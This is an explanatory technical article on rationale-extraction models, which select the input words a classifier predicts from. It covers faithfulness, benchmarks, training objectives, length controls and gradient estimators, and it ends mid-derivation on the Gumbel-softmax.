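# Learned Rationale Extraction: Models That Select the Text Behind a Prediction

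## What a rationale extractor is and what it learns from

A rationale extractor consists of two trained models that work in sequence. The first selects part of an input, usually some of the words in a text, and the second makes a prediction from that part alone. The selected part also serves as an explanation, since the prediction had to be based on it. Researchers developed the idea for neural networks because it is hard to tell from a network's inner workings why it gave a particular answer. Most of the work is on text classification.

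Much of that text is about beer. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) reprints a BeerAdvocate review of a strong Californian ale called Partridge in a Pear Tree. The reviewer gave it 4 out of 5 for look, 4.5 for smell and 4.5 for feel, which later papers call appearance, aroma and palate. The review begins "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention" (lace is foam that clings to the glass, and retention is how long the head lasts). It then describes an "Excellent aroma of dark fruit" and a "Medium thick body with low carbonation". If a model predicts a 4 for appearance, the opening sentence should justify that rating. A model that pointed to the dark fruit instead would have predicted the right rating but justified it with text about aroma.

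### A mask between two models

The system first cuts the review into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. The *selector* takes in all of them and outputs a *mask*, a list with a 1 for every token to keep and a 0 for every token to drop. The *predictor* receives only the kept tokens and outputs the label. The kept text is the *rationale*. In a formula:

$$\text{mask} = \text{selector}(\text{input}), \qquad \text{prediction} = \text{predictor}(\text{mask} \times \text{input})$$

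The multiplication runs token by token. A neural network represents each token as a vector (a row of numbers), so multiplying by 1 leaves the token unchanged and multiplying by 0 turns it into a row of zeros. The Partridge review has 64 words, leaving punctuation aside. A mask that keeps only the opening sentence has 12 ones and 52 zeros, and the predictor must produce its appearance rating from those 12 words. The input need not be text. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) also cut pictures into 196 square patches and had the selector choose among them.

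Terminology varies between papers. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which introduced this design, calls the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "selector" and "predictor". It objects to the word "rationale" because it suggests a human intention behind the choice of words that the model may not have. The paper prefers "highlight", but "rationale" has remained in use.

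This select-then-predict design provides an *exclusion guarantee*, meaning that the predictor never receives the text outside the mask. A user who disagrees with a rating can therefore point to a dropped phrase and know that the predictor did not use it. However, the guarantee covers only the dropped words themselves. Replacing a word with a zero may leave a gap visible to the predictor, and because the selector processed the entire review when placing the gaps, their positions may carry information about the dropped text.

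Lei and colleagues used only *extractive* rationales, which are subsets of the words in the input. In a written (or abstractive) explanation, a model composes new text. It can add that low retention is a fault in a beer, while an extract contains only words from the input. But a written explanation is less closely tied to the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) considers a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then comments on another model's output. The generator is trained to produce the kind of explanations people write, and nothing in that training ties them to how the other model reached its answer.

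### Faithful and plausible

The same paper separates two properties of explanations that authors often conflate, though either can occur without the other. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose a classifier takes the whole Partridge review as input and rates the appearance highly because of the word "Excellent", which describes the smell. A separate tool, trained to imitate human highlighting, then marks "light tan head". Most readers would wrongly accept that phrase as the reason for the rating.

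A real extractor produced the reverse case. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a review that complains about a beer's aroma ("stale cereal grains dominate"). An extractor of the 2016 design selected only a hyphen from the review, and the predictor correctly output "negative". No person would accept a hyphen as a reason, but it counts as faithful by the standard Jacovi and Goldberg describe in the literature, because it was provably the predictor's only input.

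The accepted standard is therefore much narrower than the definition. It covers the predictor but does not require an explanation of why the selector selected a hyphen. For this kind of reason, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim about a model until someone has verified it.

Authors also differ on which property rationale extraction is meant to provide. Dai and Goebel recommend the design because it guarantees faithfulness, which methods that explain a finished model do not. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, a 2025 paper, instead presents rationale extraction as the branch that aims at explanations people can read, while other interpretability methods often concentrate on mathematical measures of faithfulness. Both descriptions have some basis, because the argument for the architecture is about faithfulness,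 while the usual test sets, described below, measure plausibility.

Three more terms describe what a good rationale should contain. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) sets them out as formal conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the rationale alone supports the same prediction as the full text.
- *Comprehensiveness*: the text outside the rationale is clearly less informative about the label than the rationale is, so that little useful evidence stays behind.
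- *Brevity* (the paper's word is compactness): the rationale has few words, in few unbroken runs.

In the Partridge review, "Dark brown with a light tan head" might be enough for a model to predict a decent appearance rating. It would not be comprehensive, because it omits the minimal lace and low retention, which are probably why the look earned a 4 and not a 5. Keeping the whole review would be fully sufficient and comprehensive but would explain nothing, and only the brevity requirement rules it out. Lei and colleagues required only sufficiency and brevity.

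### Learning without marked words

The term "rationale" goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which had a different purpose, to train classifiers with fewer examples. The three researchers reasoned that someone who labels a film review as positive or negative has to find the telling passages anyway and might as well highlight them. One of them marked 1,800 reviews this way, highlighting an average of between eight and nine passages per review.

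The researchers then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. Their classifier was linear: it multiplies the word features of a review by a list of weights $w$ and adds up the results. For a positive review $x$ and its copy $v$, the extra requirement was

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ is a margin that the researchers set, and the classifier could violate the requirement at a cost. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. For most annotators, marking the passages roughly doubled the time per review. The rationales here were teaching material, and the finished classifier did not produce any of its own.

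Lei and colleagues instead trained on reviews and ratings alone, with no rationales marked. The rationale becomes a *latent variable*, a quantity that the system must infer on the way from input to label because the training data do not record it. The selector proposes a mask, and the predictor produces a rating from the kept words. Both models are trained to reduce the gap between that rating and the reviewer's own, together with a penalty on long or scattered selections. A 64-word review has 2<sup>64</sup> possible masks, about 18 quintillion, and none is labeled as correct.

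The system is fully supervised on the task but gets no supervision on which words to select. Papers call this "unsupervised", which can mislead; Dai and Goebel's term, "remote supervision", is more accurate. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the arrangement as a two-player game in which the predictor learns in the ordinary way to output the right label from whatever words it receives, and the selector learns to pick words that help it do so. Each depends on the other already being competent, which Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem.

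Human marks are still in use. *Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting moral language, pretrains a selector on tokens that people had marked, with a yes-or-no target for each token. The system then blends the selector's output with ordinary attention weights (the network's own weighting of its tokens), so unselected words can still contribute to the prediction and the exclusion guarantee no longer holds. Dai and Goebel's own method uses no human marks, but its small extractor learns from more than the task labels. It also learns from the selections of a larger extractor, which was trained on the labels alone.

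### Three uses of a gradient

A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. It can serve as an explanation, as a source of supervision, or as a tool for training. Label-only extractors are often described as working without gradients or saliency scores, but this is true of only some of these uses.

Gradient-based explanations use a classifier that has already been trained, and they leave its weights fixed. They measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each input token and present the highest-scoring tokens as the important ones. These scores are called saliency, and Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are two well-known saliency methods.

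As a teacher, the gradient supplies the targets. Scores from one trained model settle which words a selector should learn to keep, or which words a new predictor will receive. Liu and colleagues mention a method of this general type that Jain and colleagues published in 2020, in which a threshold on saliency scores separates the training of the selector from that of the predictor. (Saliency scores can also come from other sources than gradients.)

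During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each of the network's weights to reduce the prediction error slightly, and this step is repeated many thousands of times. Almost every neural network learns this way, including those that produce no explanations. An extractor that learns from labels alone uses gradients only for training. Once trained, its selector produces a mask without computing a gradient.

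The distinction between a teacher and a tool is less sharp than it sounds. In Dai and Goebel's version, the selector learns through the mask how the error would change if each entry were slightly larger. For a kept token, by the chain rule, this is the dot product of the token's vector and the error's gradient with respect to that vector. This is a familiar saliency score, computed here on a half-trained predictor. It is still not a teacher, because it changes with the predictor and is discarded after each update, so it never becomes a fixed target. Lei and colleagues don't use this gradient. They sample whole masks and make the selector more likely to produce the ones with low loss.

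### Test sets and overlap with human marks

Even when the training data contain no marked words, researchers need some to check the result. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) names BeerAdvocate and HotelReviews as the two common datasets for this.

BeerAdvocate is the larger, with 1,586,259 reviews. McAuley and colleagues first hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label each sentence in 1,000 reviews by the aspect it discusses. The labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30 per cent of cases, a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Two people who could answer questions about beer then labelled the same reviews and agreed with a kappa of 0.93. Lei and colleagues used the annotated set, 994 reviews by their count, to test rationales. The labels give the topic of each sentence but do not show which of its words explain the reviewer's rating.

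The ratings for different aspects are also correlated, at 63.5 per cent on average, so words about smell can help predict the appearance rating. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings diverge, about 80,000 to 90,000 for each aspect.

The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor, via Wang, Lu and Zhai's *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*. For *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had annotators mark the relevant words in 200 reviews for each of three aspects. They counted a rating above 3 as positive and one below 3 as negative. The table shows their figures beside those for beer from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). The last column is calculated by division.

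| Aspect | Marked reviews | Average length | Average marked length | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 994 | 126.8 | 22.6 | 18% |
| Beer, aroma | 994 | 126.8 | 18.4 | 15% |
| Beer, palate | 994 | 126.8 | 13.4 | 11% |
| Hotel, location | 200 | 157.1 | 13.4 | 9% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 200 | 149.4 | 13.2 | 9% |
| Hotel, service | 200 | 154.5 | 17.5 | 11% |

The comparison itself is a matter of counting. Suppose an annotator marks the 12 words of the Partridge review's opening sentence, and a selector keeps eight words: "brown", "light tan head", "minimal lace" and, by mistake, "Excellent aroma". Six of the eight kept words lie inside the human marking, so *precision* is 6/8, or 0.75. Those six are half of the 12 marked words, so *recall* is 0.5. The *F1 score* combines the two as a harmonic mean:

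$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 + 0.5} = 0.6$$

Papers such as *MARE* (2024) report these figures together with *sparsity*, the share of all tokens that the mask keeps, which here is 8 of 64, or 12.5 per cent. A model can easily inflate precision alone by keeping only one obviously relevant word, or recall alone by keeping every token.

Even a sensible selection can lose points. A mask that kept every word of the opening sentence except "with", "a" and "and" would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.75, even though the missing words don't matter. Human annotators also differ in what they mark. In the film-review study by Zaidan and colleagues, one annotator marked about 5 passages per review and another about 11. About 80 per cent of the first annotator's passages overlapped with the second's, but only 40 per cent of the second's overlapped with the first's. In four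 cases, one annotator marked a passage as support for a positive verdict and another marked part of the same passage as support for a negative one.

The larger limitation is that overlap with human marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The lone hyphen from the aroma review has an F1 score close to zero, although it accurately shows what the predictor received. The tool that imitates human highlighters could score close to 1 even if the classifier beside it still relied on "Excellent".

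## The objective of predicting from selected words alone

Overlap with human marks is used to evaluate an extractor after training, not to train it. The selector learns by minimizing a single loss, which is the prediction error plus a penalty for the selected words. Lei and colleagues presented this loss in November 2016 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and many later extractors use some version of it. Selecting more words usually reduces the error but increases the penalty.

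### From selection probabilities to a cost

For every training review, the computation runs as follows.

1. The selector processes the review forwards and backwards with a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and carries a running summary along. From the two summaries at each word, it computes a probability of keeping that word.
2. The system draws a mask at random from these probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.9 gets a 1 in nine draws out of ten.
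3. The predictor, also a recurrent network, processes the kept words and outputs a rating between 0 and 1, the scale to which the researchers converted the stars.
4. The system squares the difference between this rating and the reviewer's.
5. It adds a penalty for long or scattered selections.

Written out, the cost of one mask is

$$\text{cost} = (\text{predicted} - \text{actual rating})^2 + \lambda_1 \times (\text{words selected}) + \lambda_2 \times (\text{switches})$$

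A switch is a point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. One unbroken phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, and five isolated words have ten. The researchers set the constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> before training.

Because the mask is random, training minimizes the *expected* cost, which is the average over all possible masks, each weighted by its probability. For a five-word text that means 32 masks. The beer reviews average about 145 words, which rules out adding up every case, so Lei and colleagues draw a few masks per review and average over those. (How a random draw can train the selector is the subject of the next section.)

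They tried two kinds of selector. With *independent* selection, the selector fixes a probability for every word and the system then draws each word separately:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $z_t$ is the mask entry for word $t$. The probability of keeping each word depends on the whole review, but the entries are drawn independently. If "amber" and "colour" each have a probability of 0.6, the mask will keep exactly one of them in 48 per cent of draws.

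With *sequential* selection, each probability also depends on the choices made so far:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

A small extra recurrent layer tracks the selector's earlier choices. The selector can therefore keep "colour" whenever it has kept "amber" and drop it otherwise, so it never splits the phrase. It can also skip a word that it has already selected in the review. The layer adds about a tenth to the selector's size (358,000 parameters against 323,000).

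### A five-word example

Suppose an invented review, "lovely amber colour but stale", has a high rating for appearance, and that λ<sub>1</sub> is 0.01 and λ<sub>2</sub> is 0.02. The third column gives the predictor's assumed errors, which correspond to missing the rating by half a star, one star and two stars on the converted scale.

| Mask | Kept words | Squared error | Words | Switches | Cost, λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.01 | Cost, λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.02 |
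|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | lovely amber colour | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10000 | lovely | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10001 | lovely, stale | 0.16 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

At the first setting, the three-word phrase has the lowest objective value. Including "amber colour" lowers the error by 0.03, which outweighs the added penalty as long as the penalty per word is below 0.015. When λ<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.02, the added penalty exceeds the reduction in error, and "lovely" alone has the lowest value.

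The review, the rating and the predictor's errors are the same in both cases, but one user would learn that the rating rests on the colour of the beer, while the other would see only a word of praise that could apply to anything. The penalty therefore partly determines what counts as the explanation. A word may be missing from a rationale because it did not help the prediction, or because it helped too little to outweigh the penalty for selecting it.

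Keeping all five words avoids every switch and has a total penalty of 0.05 at the first setting, the same as keeping the first three. The two masks then differ only in prediction error, and keeping the whole text is worse if "stale" misleads the predictor about appearance. An empty mask has no penalty, so a high enough λ<sub>1</sub> leaves no rationale.

The real penalties were much smaller per word, because real reviews are longer. Lei and colleagues used values of λ<sub>1</sub> between 0.0002 and 0.0004, with λ<sub>2</sub> twice as large, and chose them to keep rationales from being too long or too short. At 0.0003, a rationale of 19 words (13 per cent of an average review) adds nearly 0.006 to the objective, before counting the penalty for switches. A predictor they trained on full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087. The length penalty was therefore about two-thirds as large as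 the error, far too large to be only a tie-breaker.

### How well the 2016 extractor found the right sentences

The training data strongly influenced the results. Ratings for two aspects of the same beer correlate at up to 79.1 per cent, and the researchers trained only on reviews in which the ratings diverge. To find these reviews, they fitted a linear regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other four, then selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors. They left out taste because its rating still correlated at more than 50 per cent with the overall rating after this selection.

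They compared their selectors with two other models. One was a linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) over single words and word pairs, from which they took the highest-weighted features. The other was a neural network with attention, from which they took the highest-weighted words. All the methods kept nearly the same share of the text, 13 or 14 per cent for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate. The table gives precision in per cent.

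| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent selection | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Sequential selection | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Sequential selection also learned faster, but the two versions ended with similar results, which suggests that the penalty on switches was already the main reason phrases stayed together. For the smell rating, both versions selected poorly early in training and improved after a few passes through the data.

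These percentages are high partly because the researchers counted a selected word as correct if it appeared anywhere in a sentence that annotators had assigned to the right aspect. A selector that kept only "a" and "the" from the appearance sentences would score 100 per cent. The test therefore shows only that the selector found the right part of the review. The scores are still well above chance, since the annotated sentences for each aspect make up less than a fifth of the text and random words would score below 20 per cent.

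The near-perfect figures also depend on the choice of training reviews. When ratings for look and smell are strongly correlated, the objective only weakly favors sentences about one over sentences about the other. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by choosing reviews in which the two ratings were less correlated, so the figures can't be attributed to the objective alone.

### A test without marked words

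In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues used no human marks and tested whether a rationale could replace the full text. They used AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, with 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar. The predictor turned each question into a vector, and training pushed the vectors of similar questions closer together than those of random ones. At test time, the system ranked 20 candidates for each question by similarity.

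The measure was mean average precision (MAP). Average precision for one query is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the truly similar questions. If the similar questions rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. MAP is the mean of these averages over all queries.

| Text used | Share of words | MAP, development set | MAP, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
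| Title only | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body only | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent selection | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent selection | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Sequential selection | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Sequential selection | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

The paper reports that the rationales reach a MAP of up to 56.5 per cent, close to the titles, but that figure is from the development set. On the test set, the best rationales scored 55.6 per cent, 2.6 points above the question bodies and 4.4 points below the titles. Sequential selection did slightly better than the full body with about a ninth of the words, so it discarded a good deal of noise.

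On average, the selected words were a worse summary than the titles people had written. The selector processed title and body together, so it could have kept only the title, which was about 10 per cent of the words. But it reached a low loss on the training data without learning to do so. Some of its other choices were sensible, such as error messages from the body, which rarely appear in titles and help to identify the same fault elsewhere.

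### What the cost measures in terms of information

Later work usually sorts the ratings into positive and negative and replaces squared error with *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. A predictor that is always certain and always right has a cross-entropy of zero.

Call the label $Y$ and the rationale $Z$. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the rationale is known and used as well as possible. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

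$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,q(Y \mid Z)\big)$$

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. If the predictor is as good as it can be, only the first part remains:

$$\min_{q}\ \text{cross-entropy} = H(Y \mid Z)$$

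The *mutual information* between label and rationale is the amount by which knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

The dataset fixes $H(Y)$, so whatever lowers $H(Y \mid Z)$ raises $I(Y;Z)$ by the same amount. A selector that minimizes the best achievable cross-entropy therefore picks the words that carry the most information about the label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, call this the maximum mutual information criterion and describe it as the most common one for rationales. (For squared error the argument has the same shape, but the part that remains is the variance of the ratings among reviews with the same rationale, and not an entropy.)

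The derivation makes the strong assumption that the predictor is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and has been trained to its optimum for the rationales that the selector currently produces. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive, so the label has one bit of uncertainty. One phrase indicates the correct label 90 per cent of the time and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while another does so 80 per cent of the time and leaves 0.72. An ideal predictor would lead the selector to choose the first phrase. But a predictor that has learned only from the second phrase, and gives both labels equal probability when it sees the first, has a loss of 1 bit on the first and 0.72 on the second. The selector will then prefer the less informative phrase. Throughout joint training the predictor is still approaching its optimum, so the selector minimizes the sum of the remaining uncertainty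 about the label and the predictor's excess loss.

Even with an ideal predictor, the criterion has no preference for short text, because no rationale can carry more information about the label than the whole input does. (Nor does it demand all the evidence, since Liu and colleagues found that its returns diminish once part of the evidence is in.)

### Setting the length

The 2016 penalty adds λ<sub>1</sub> to the loss for each selected word, so the length of the rationale is known only after training. The right value of λ<sub>1</sub> also depends on the scale of the prediction loss. For AskUbuntu, where the prediction loss was of a different kind, Lei and colleagues needed values between 0.008 and 0.015, at least 20 times those for beer reviews.

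Chang and colleagues instead name the share of the text that the selector should keep. With $N$ words in the text and a target share $\alpha$, their penalty is

$$\mu_1 \left| \frac{\text{expected words selected}}{N} - \alpha \right| + \mu_2 \times (\text{expected switches})$$

where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the two terms. For a 64-word review and a target of 15 per cent, the first term is zero at between nine and ten words and grows in both directions. Keeping too little now costs as much as keeping too much. The penalty only pulls towards the target and does not enforce it, and Chang and colleagues found that its constants need careful tuning.

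According to Liu and colleagues, this has become the most widely used control. In 2025 they used it to retrain the 2016 design on reviews labelled positive or negative, adjusting the target until about 15 per cent of the words remained. Averaged over five runs, precision was 75.0 per cent for beer appearance and 67.0 per cent for aroma, where the standard deviation between runs was 12.1 points. The 2016 figures were 96.3 and 95.1 per cent. The gap has no single cause, because the network, the labels and the training reviews all differed, and the share of words kept for aroma was twice as large as in 2016. But it does show that the early figures do not carry over to other set-ups.

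A target share can also force errors. In the hotel reviews, annotators marked only 8.9 per cent of the words as evidence about cleanliness. A selector that keeps 15.3 per cent of the words must include some unmarked ones, so its precision can be at most about 58 per cent. The measured precision was 28.1 per cent.

The strictest control is a fixed number of words, *k*. The selector scores every word and keeps the *k* highest. Chang and colleagues also describe a version for phrases, in which the selector scores every possible starting point and keeps an unbroken run of a set length from the best one. This version needs no penalty for length or switches, because every mask is a single run of the set length. In the five-word review, a run of three could only be "lovely amber colour", "amber colour but" or "colour but stale". The drawback is that the rationale is the same length whether a reviewer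 dismisses a beer's looks in two words or describes them for three lines, and a single run can include evidence from two separate places only if it also covers everything between them.

### The information bottleneck

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) also derive the length control from information theory in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that retains as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. In the symbols above, with $X$ for the input, $I(X;Z)$ should be low and $I(Z;Y)$ high. Because $I(X;Z)$ is too hard to compute, they minimize an upper bound on it.

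Their selector chooses whole sentences. It gives sentence $j$ a probability $\theta_j$ of staying in, and training compares this with a *prior*, a fixed probability $\pi$ that the researchers set in advance for every sentence. The loss is

$$\text{expected cross-entropy} + \beta \sum_j \left[ \theta_j \ln \frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j) \ln \frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi} \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the selector's probability and the prior π, and β sets its weight. If people tend to mark 20 per cent of a document, π can be 0.2. The divergence is then zero for a sentence with a probability of exactly 0.2, 1.61 for one that the selector is certain to keep, and 0.22 for one that it is certain to drop.

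For a selector that is certain about every sentence, this amounts to a fixed penalty of 1.39 per kept sentence, much like the 2016 penalty. In general, this fixed penalty is ln((1−π)/π), which falls to zero when π reaches one half, so Paranjape and colleagues keep π below that. The prior acts as a target share only to the extent that the selector is unsure.

They acknowledge a gap in the theory, which is that the added term pushes the *mask* to be independent of the text but does not guarantee that the *rationale* contains little of it. A mask of all ones, for example, is the same for every document but keeps all the text. In practice, a low π prevents this. When they let the model learn π during training, it kept 98 per cent of the sentences in film reviews and 96 per cent in a fact-checking task. These shares fell to 45 and 14 per cent only after they restored a term that the derivation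 had dropped as constant, which added another number to set by hand.

They tested the method with two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on five tasks from ERASER, a collection of datasets in which people have marked the evidence. The comparison method penalizes length only above the threshold π. The table gives the F1 score on the task itself, averaged over five runs, and the average share of sentences that the sampled masks select.

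| Task | Full text, F1 | Penalty, F1 | Bottleneck, F1 | Target share | Penalty, share kept | Bottleneck, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
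| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The bottleneck's clearest gain is in control over length. It came within two percentage points of the target on every task, while the penalty kept only 4 per cent of the sentences in BoolQ when it could have kept 20. The gains in prediction are smaller, between 0.4 and 2.2 points. For the final scores, every method kept the same top-ranked share π of the sentences in each document, so the bottleneck's advantage in prediction must come from ranking the sentences better.

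Agreement with human marks, measured by token F1, also improved, from 22.8 to 27.5 on film reviews and from 21.7 to 24.9 on MultiRC. Both scores were still lower than those obtained by treating the full text as the rationale, which were 35.1 and 29.1. Adding human marks for a quarter of the training examples raised the task score to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, close to the scores with the full text, but lowered it to 63.4 on BoolQ.

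Even without those examples, human marks influenced the results, because Paranjape and colleagues chose π and the other settings by how well the rationales matched human marks on the development data. For the beer reviews, only the test set has marks, so they tuned on it. The overlap they report there (53.1 for the bottleneck and 49.3 for the penalty) is therefore probably higher than either method would reach on new reviews.

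## Training through a yes-or-no choice

A neural network learns by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying derivatives to find how each weight affected the result. In an extractor, this chain runs from the loss through the predictor to the mask, and from the mask to the selector. It breaks at the mask. Suppose that the selector keeps every word with a probability above 0.5 and gives "amber" a probability of 0.48. If its weights change slightly and the probability rises to 0.49, the mask entry is still 0, the predictor receives the same text and the loss does not move. At 0.5 the entry jumps to 1. The derivative of such a choice is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, as Maddison, Mnih and Teh point out in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016). One factor of zero makes the whole product zero, so the selector gets no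 gradient from the prediction error. Drawing the mask at random changes where the jump lies but does not remove it. (The predictor has no such problem, because a masked review is an ordinary input to it.)

The expected loss, which training minimizes, changes smoothly with the selector's weights. Slightly raising the probability of selecting "amber" makes the masks that contain it slightly more likely, which shifts the average a little. But computing the gradient exactly would require going through every mask, and *n* words have 2<sup>n</sup> masks. A 145-word beer review has about 4 × 10<sup>43</sup>, which would take more than 10<sup>27</sup> years at a billion masks per second.

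### Learning from a few random masks

Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a small sample of masks. Write $c(z)$ for the cost of mask $z$ and $p(z)$ for the probability that the selector gives it. The gradient of the expected cost with respect to the selector's weights is

$$\nabla \sum_z p(z)\,c(z) \;=\; \sum_z c(z)\,\nabla p(z) \;=\; \sum_z p(z)\,c(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)$$

The middle expression is not an average over masks, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. The last step uses the identity ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p* to rewrite it as the average of $c(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)$ over masks drawn from the selector, which a few draws can approximate. This is the *score-function estimator*, which Ronald Williams named REINFORCE in a 1992 paper. It uses the cost of each sampled mask but not the derivative of the cost with respect to the mask, and it is *unbiased*, meaning that its average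 is the true gradient.

We can work through the estimator by hand for a single word. Selectors usually output a *logit* $a$, a real number that the sigmoid function turns into the probability that the word is in the mask, $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. For a yes-or-no entry $z$, the derivative of $\log p(z)$ with respect to the logit is $z - p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.2 if the word is in the mask and 1.0 if it is not. The expected loss is then $1 - 0.8p$. Since $p$ changes with the logit at a rate of $p(1-p) = 0.25$, the true gradient is −0.8 × 0.25 = −0.2. Training moves against the gradient, so the logit should rise.

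| Draw | Cost | *z* − *p* | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 0.6 from the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word kept | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Word dropped | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The two estimates average −0.2, as they should, but neither is close to it, and one has the wrong sign. When the draw keeps the word, the update makes keeping it less likely, even though keeping it was the better choice. Because every loss is positive, each update lowers the probability of the mask just drawn, and the selector improves only because the updates lower the probability of bad masks more than that of good ones. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.3, larger than the magnitude of the gradient. Averaging 100 draws would reduce it to 0.03 but would require 100 runs of the predictor.

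The last column subtracts a *baseline* of 0.6, the average cost. Each cost is now measured relative to that average, and both draws give exactly −0.2. Subtracting a constant $b$ leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the extra term is $b \sum_z \nabla p(z)$, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The noise in the first estimate therefore carried no information about the word and came from the general level of the costs, which a baseline can remove.

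A perfect result like this requires a single word at a probability of one half. At $p = 0.9$, the average cost is 0.28, and subtracting it reduces the standard deviation only from 0.28 to 0.19, while the gradient has shrunk to −0.07. Other words also add noise because they all share one cost. Suppose that a second word raises or lowers the cost by 0.2, depending on its own coin toss. With the baseline of 0.6, the estimates for the first word then vary between −0.1 and −0.3 because of the second word's effect on the cost. In a real review, more than a hundred words add noise to one another's estimates. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of the estimator grows in proportion to the number of sampled entries.

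Making the baseline depend on the input can improve it, since some reviews are hard to rate under any mask. INVASE, an extractor of this kind, subtracts the loss of a second predictor that receives the full input (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021, *Have We Learned to Explain?*). Even so, Paranjape and colleagues tried REINFORCE for their sentence selector, found it "quite unstable with high variance" and replaced it.

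### Replacing the switch with a dial

Their replacement was the *Gumbel-softmax*, which Maddison and colleagues call the *Concrete* distribution. The two groups developed it independently and published it in the same month. It starts from another way of making a random choice. For options with probabilities $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k$, add random noise $g_i$ to each log probability and take the option with the largest total. If $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, with $u_i$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, each option wins with exactly its own probability. The noise no longer depends on the selector, which leaves "take the largest" as the only step without a useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a smooth one:

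$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

For a single word with logit $a$, this reduces to a noisy sigmoid:

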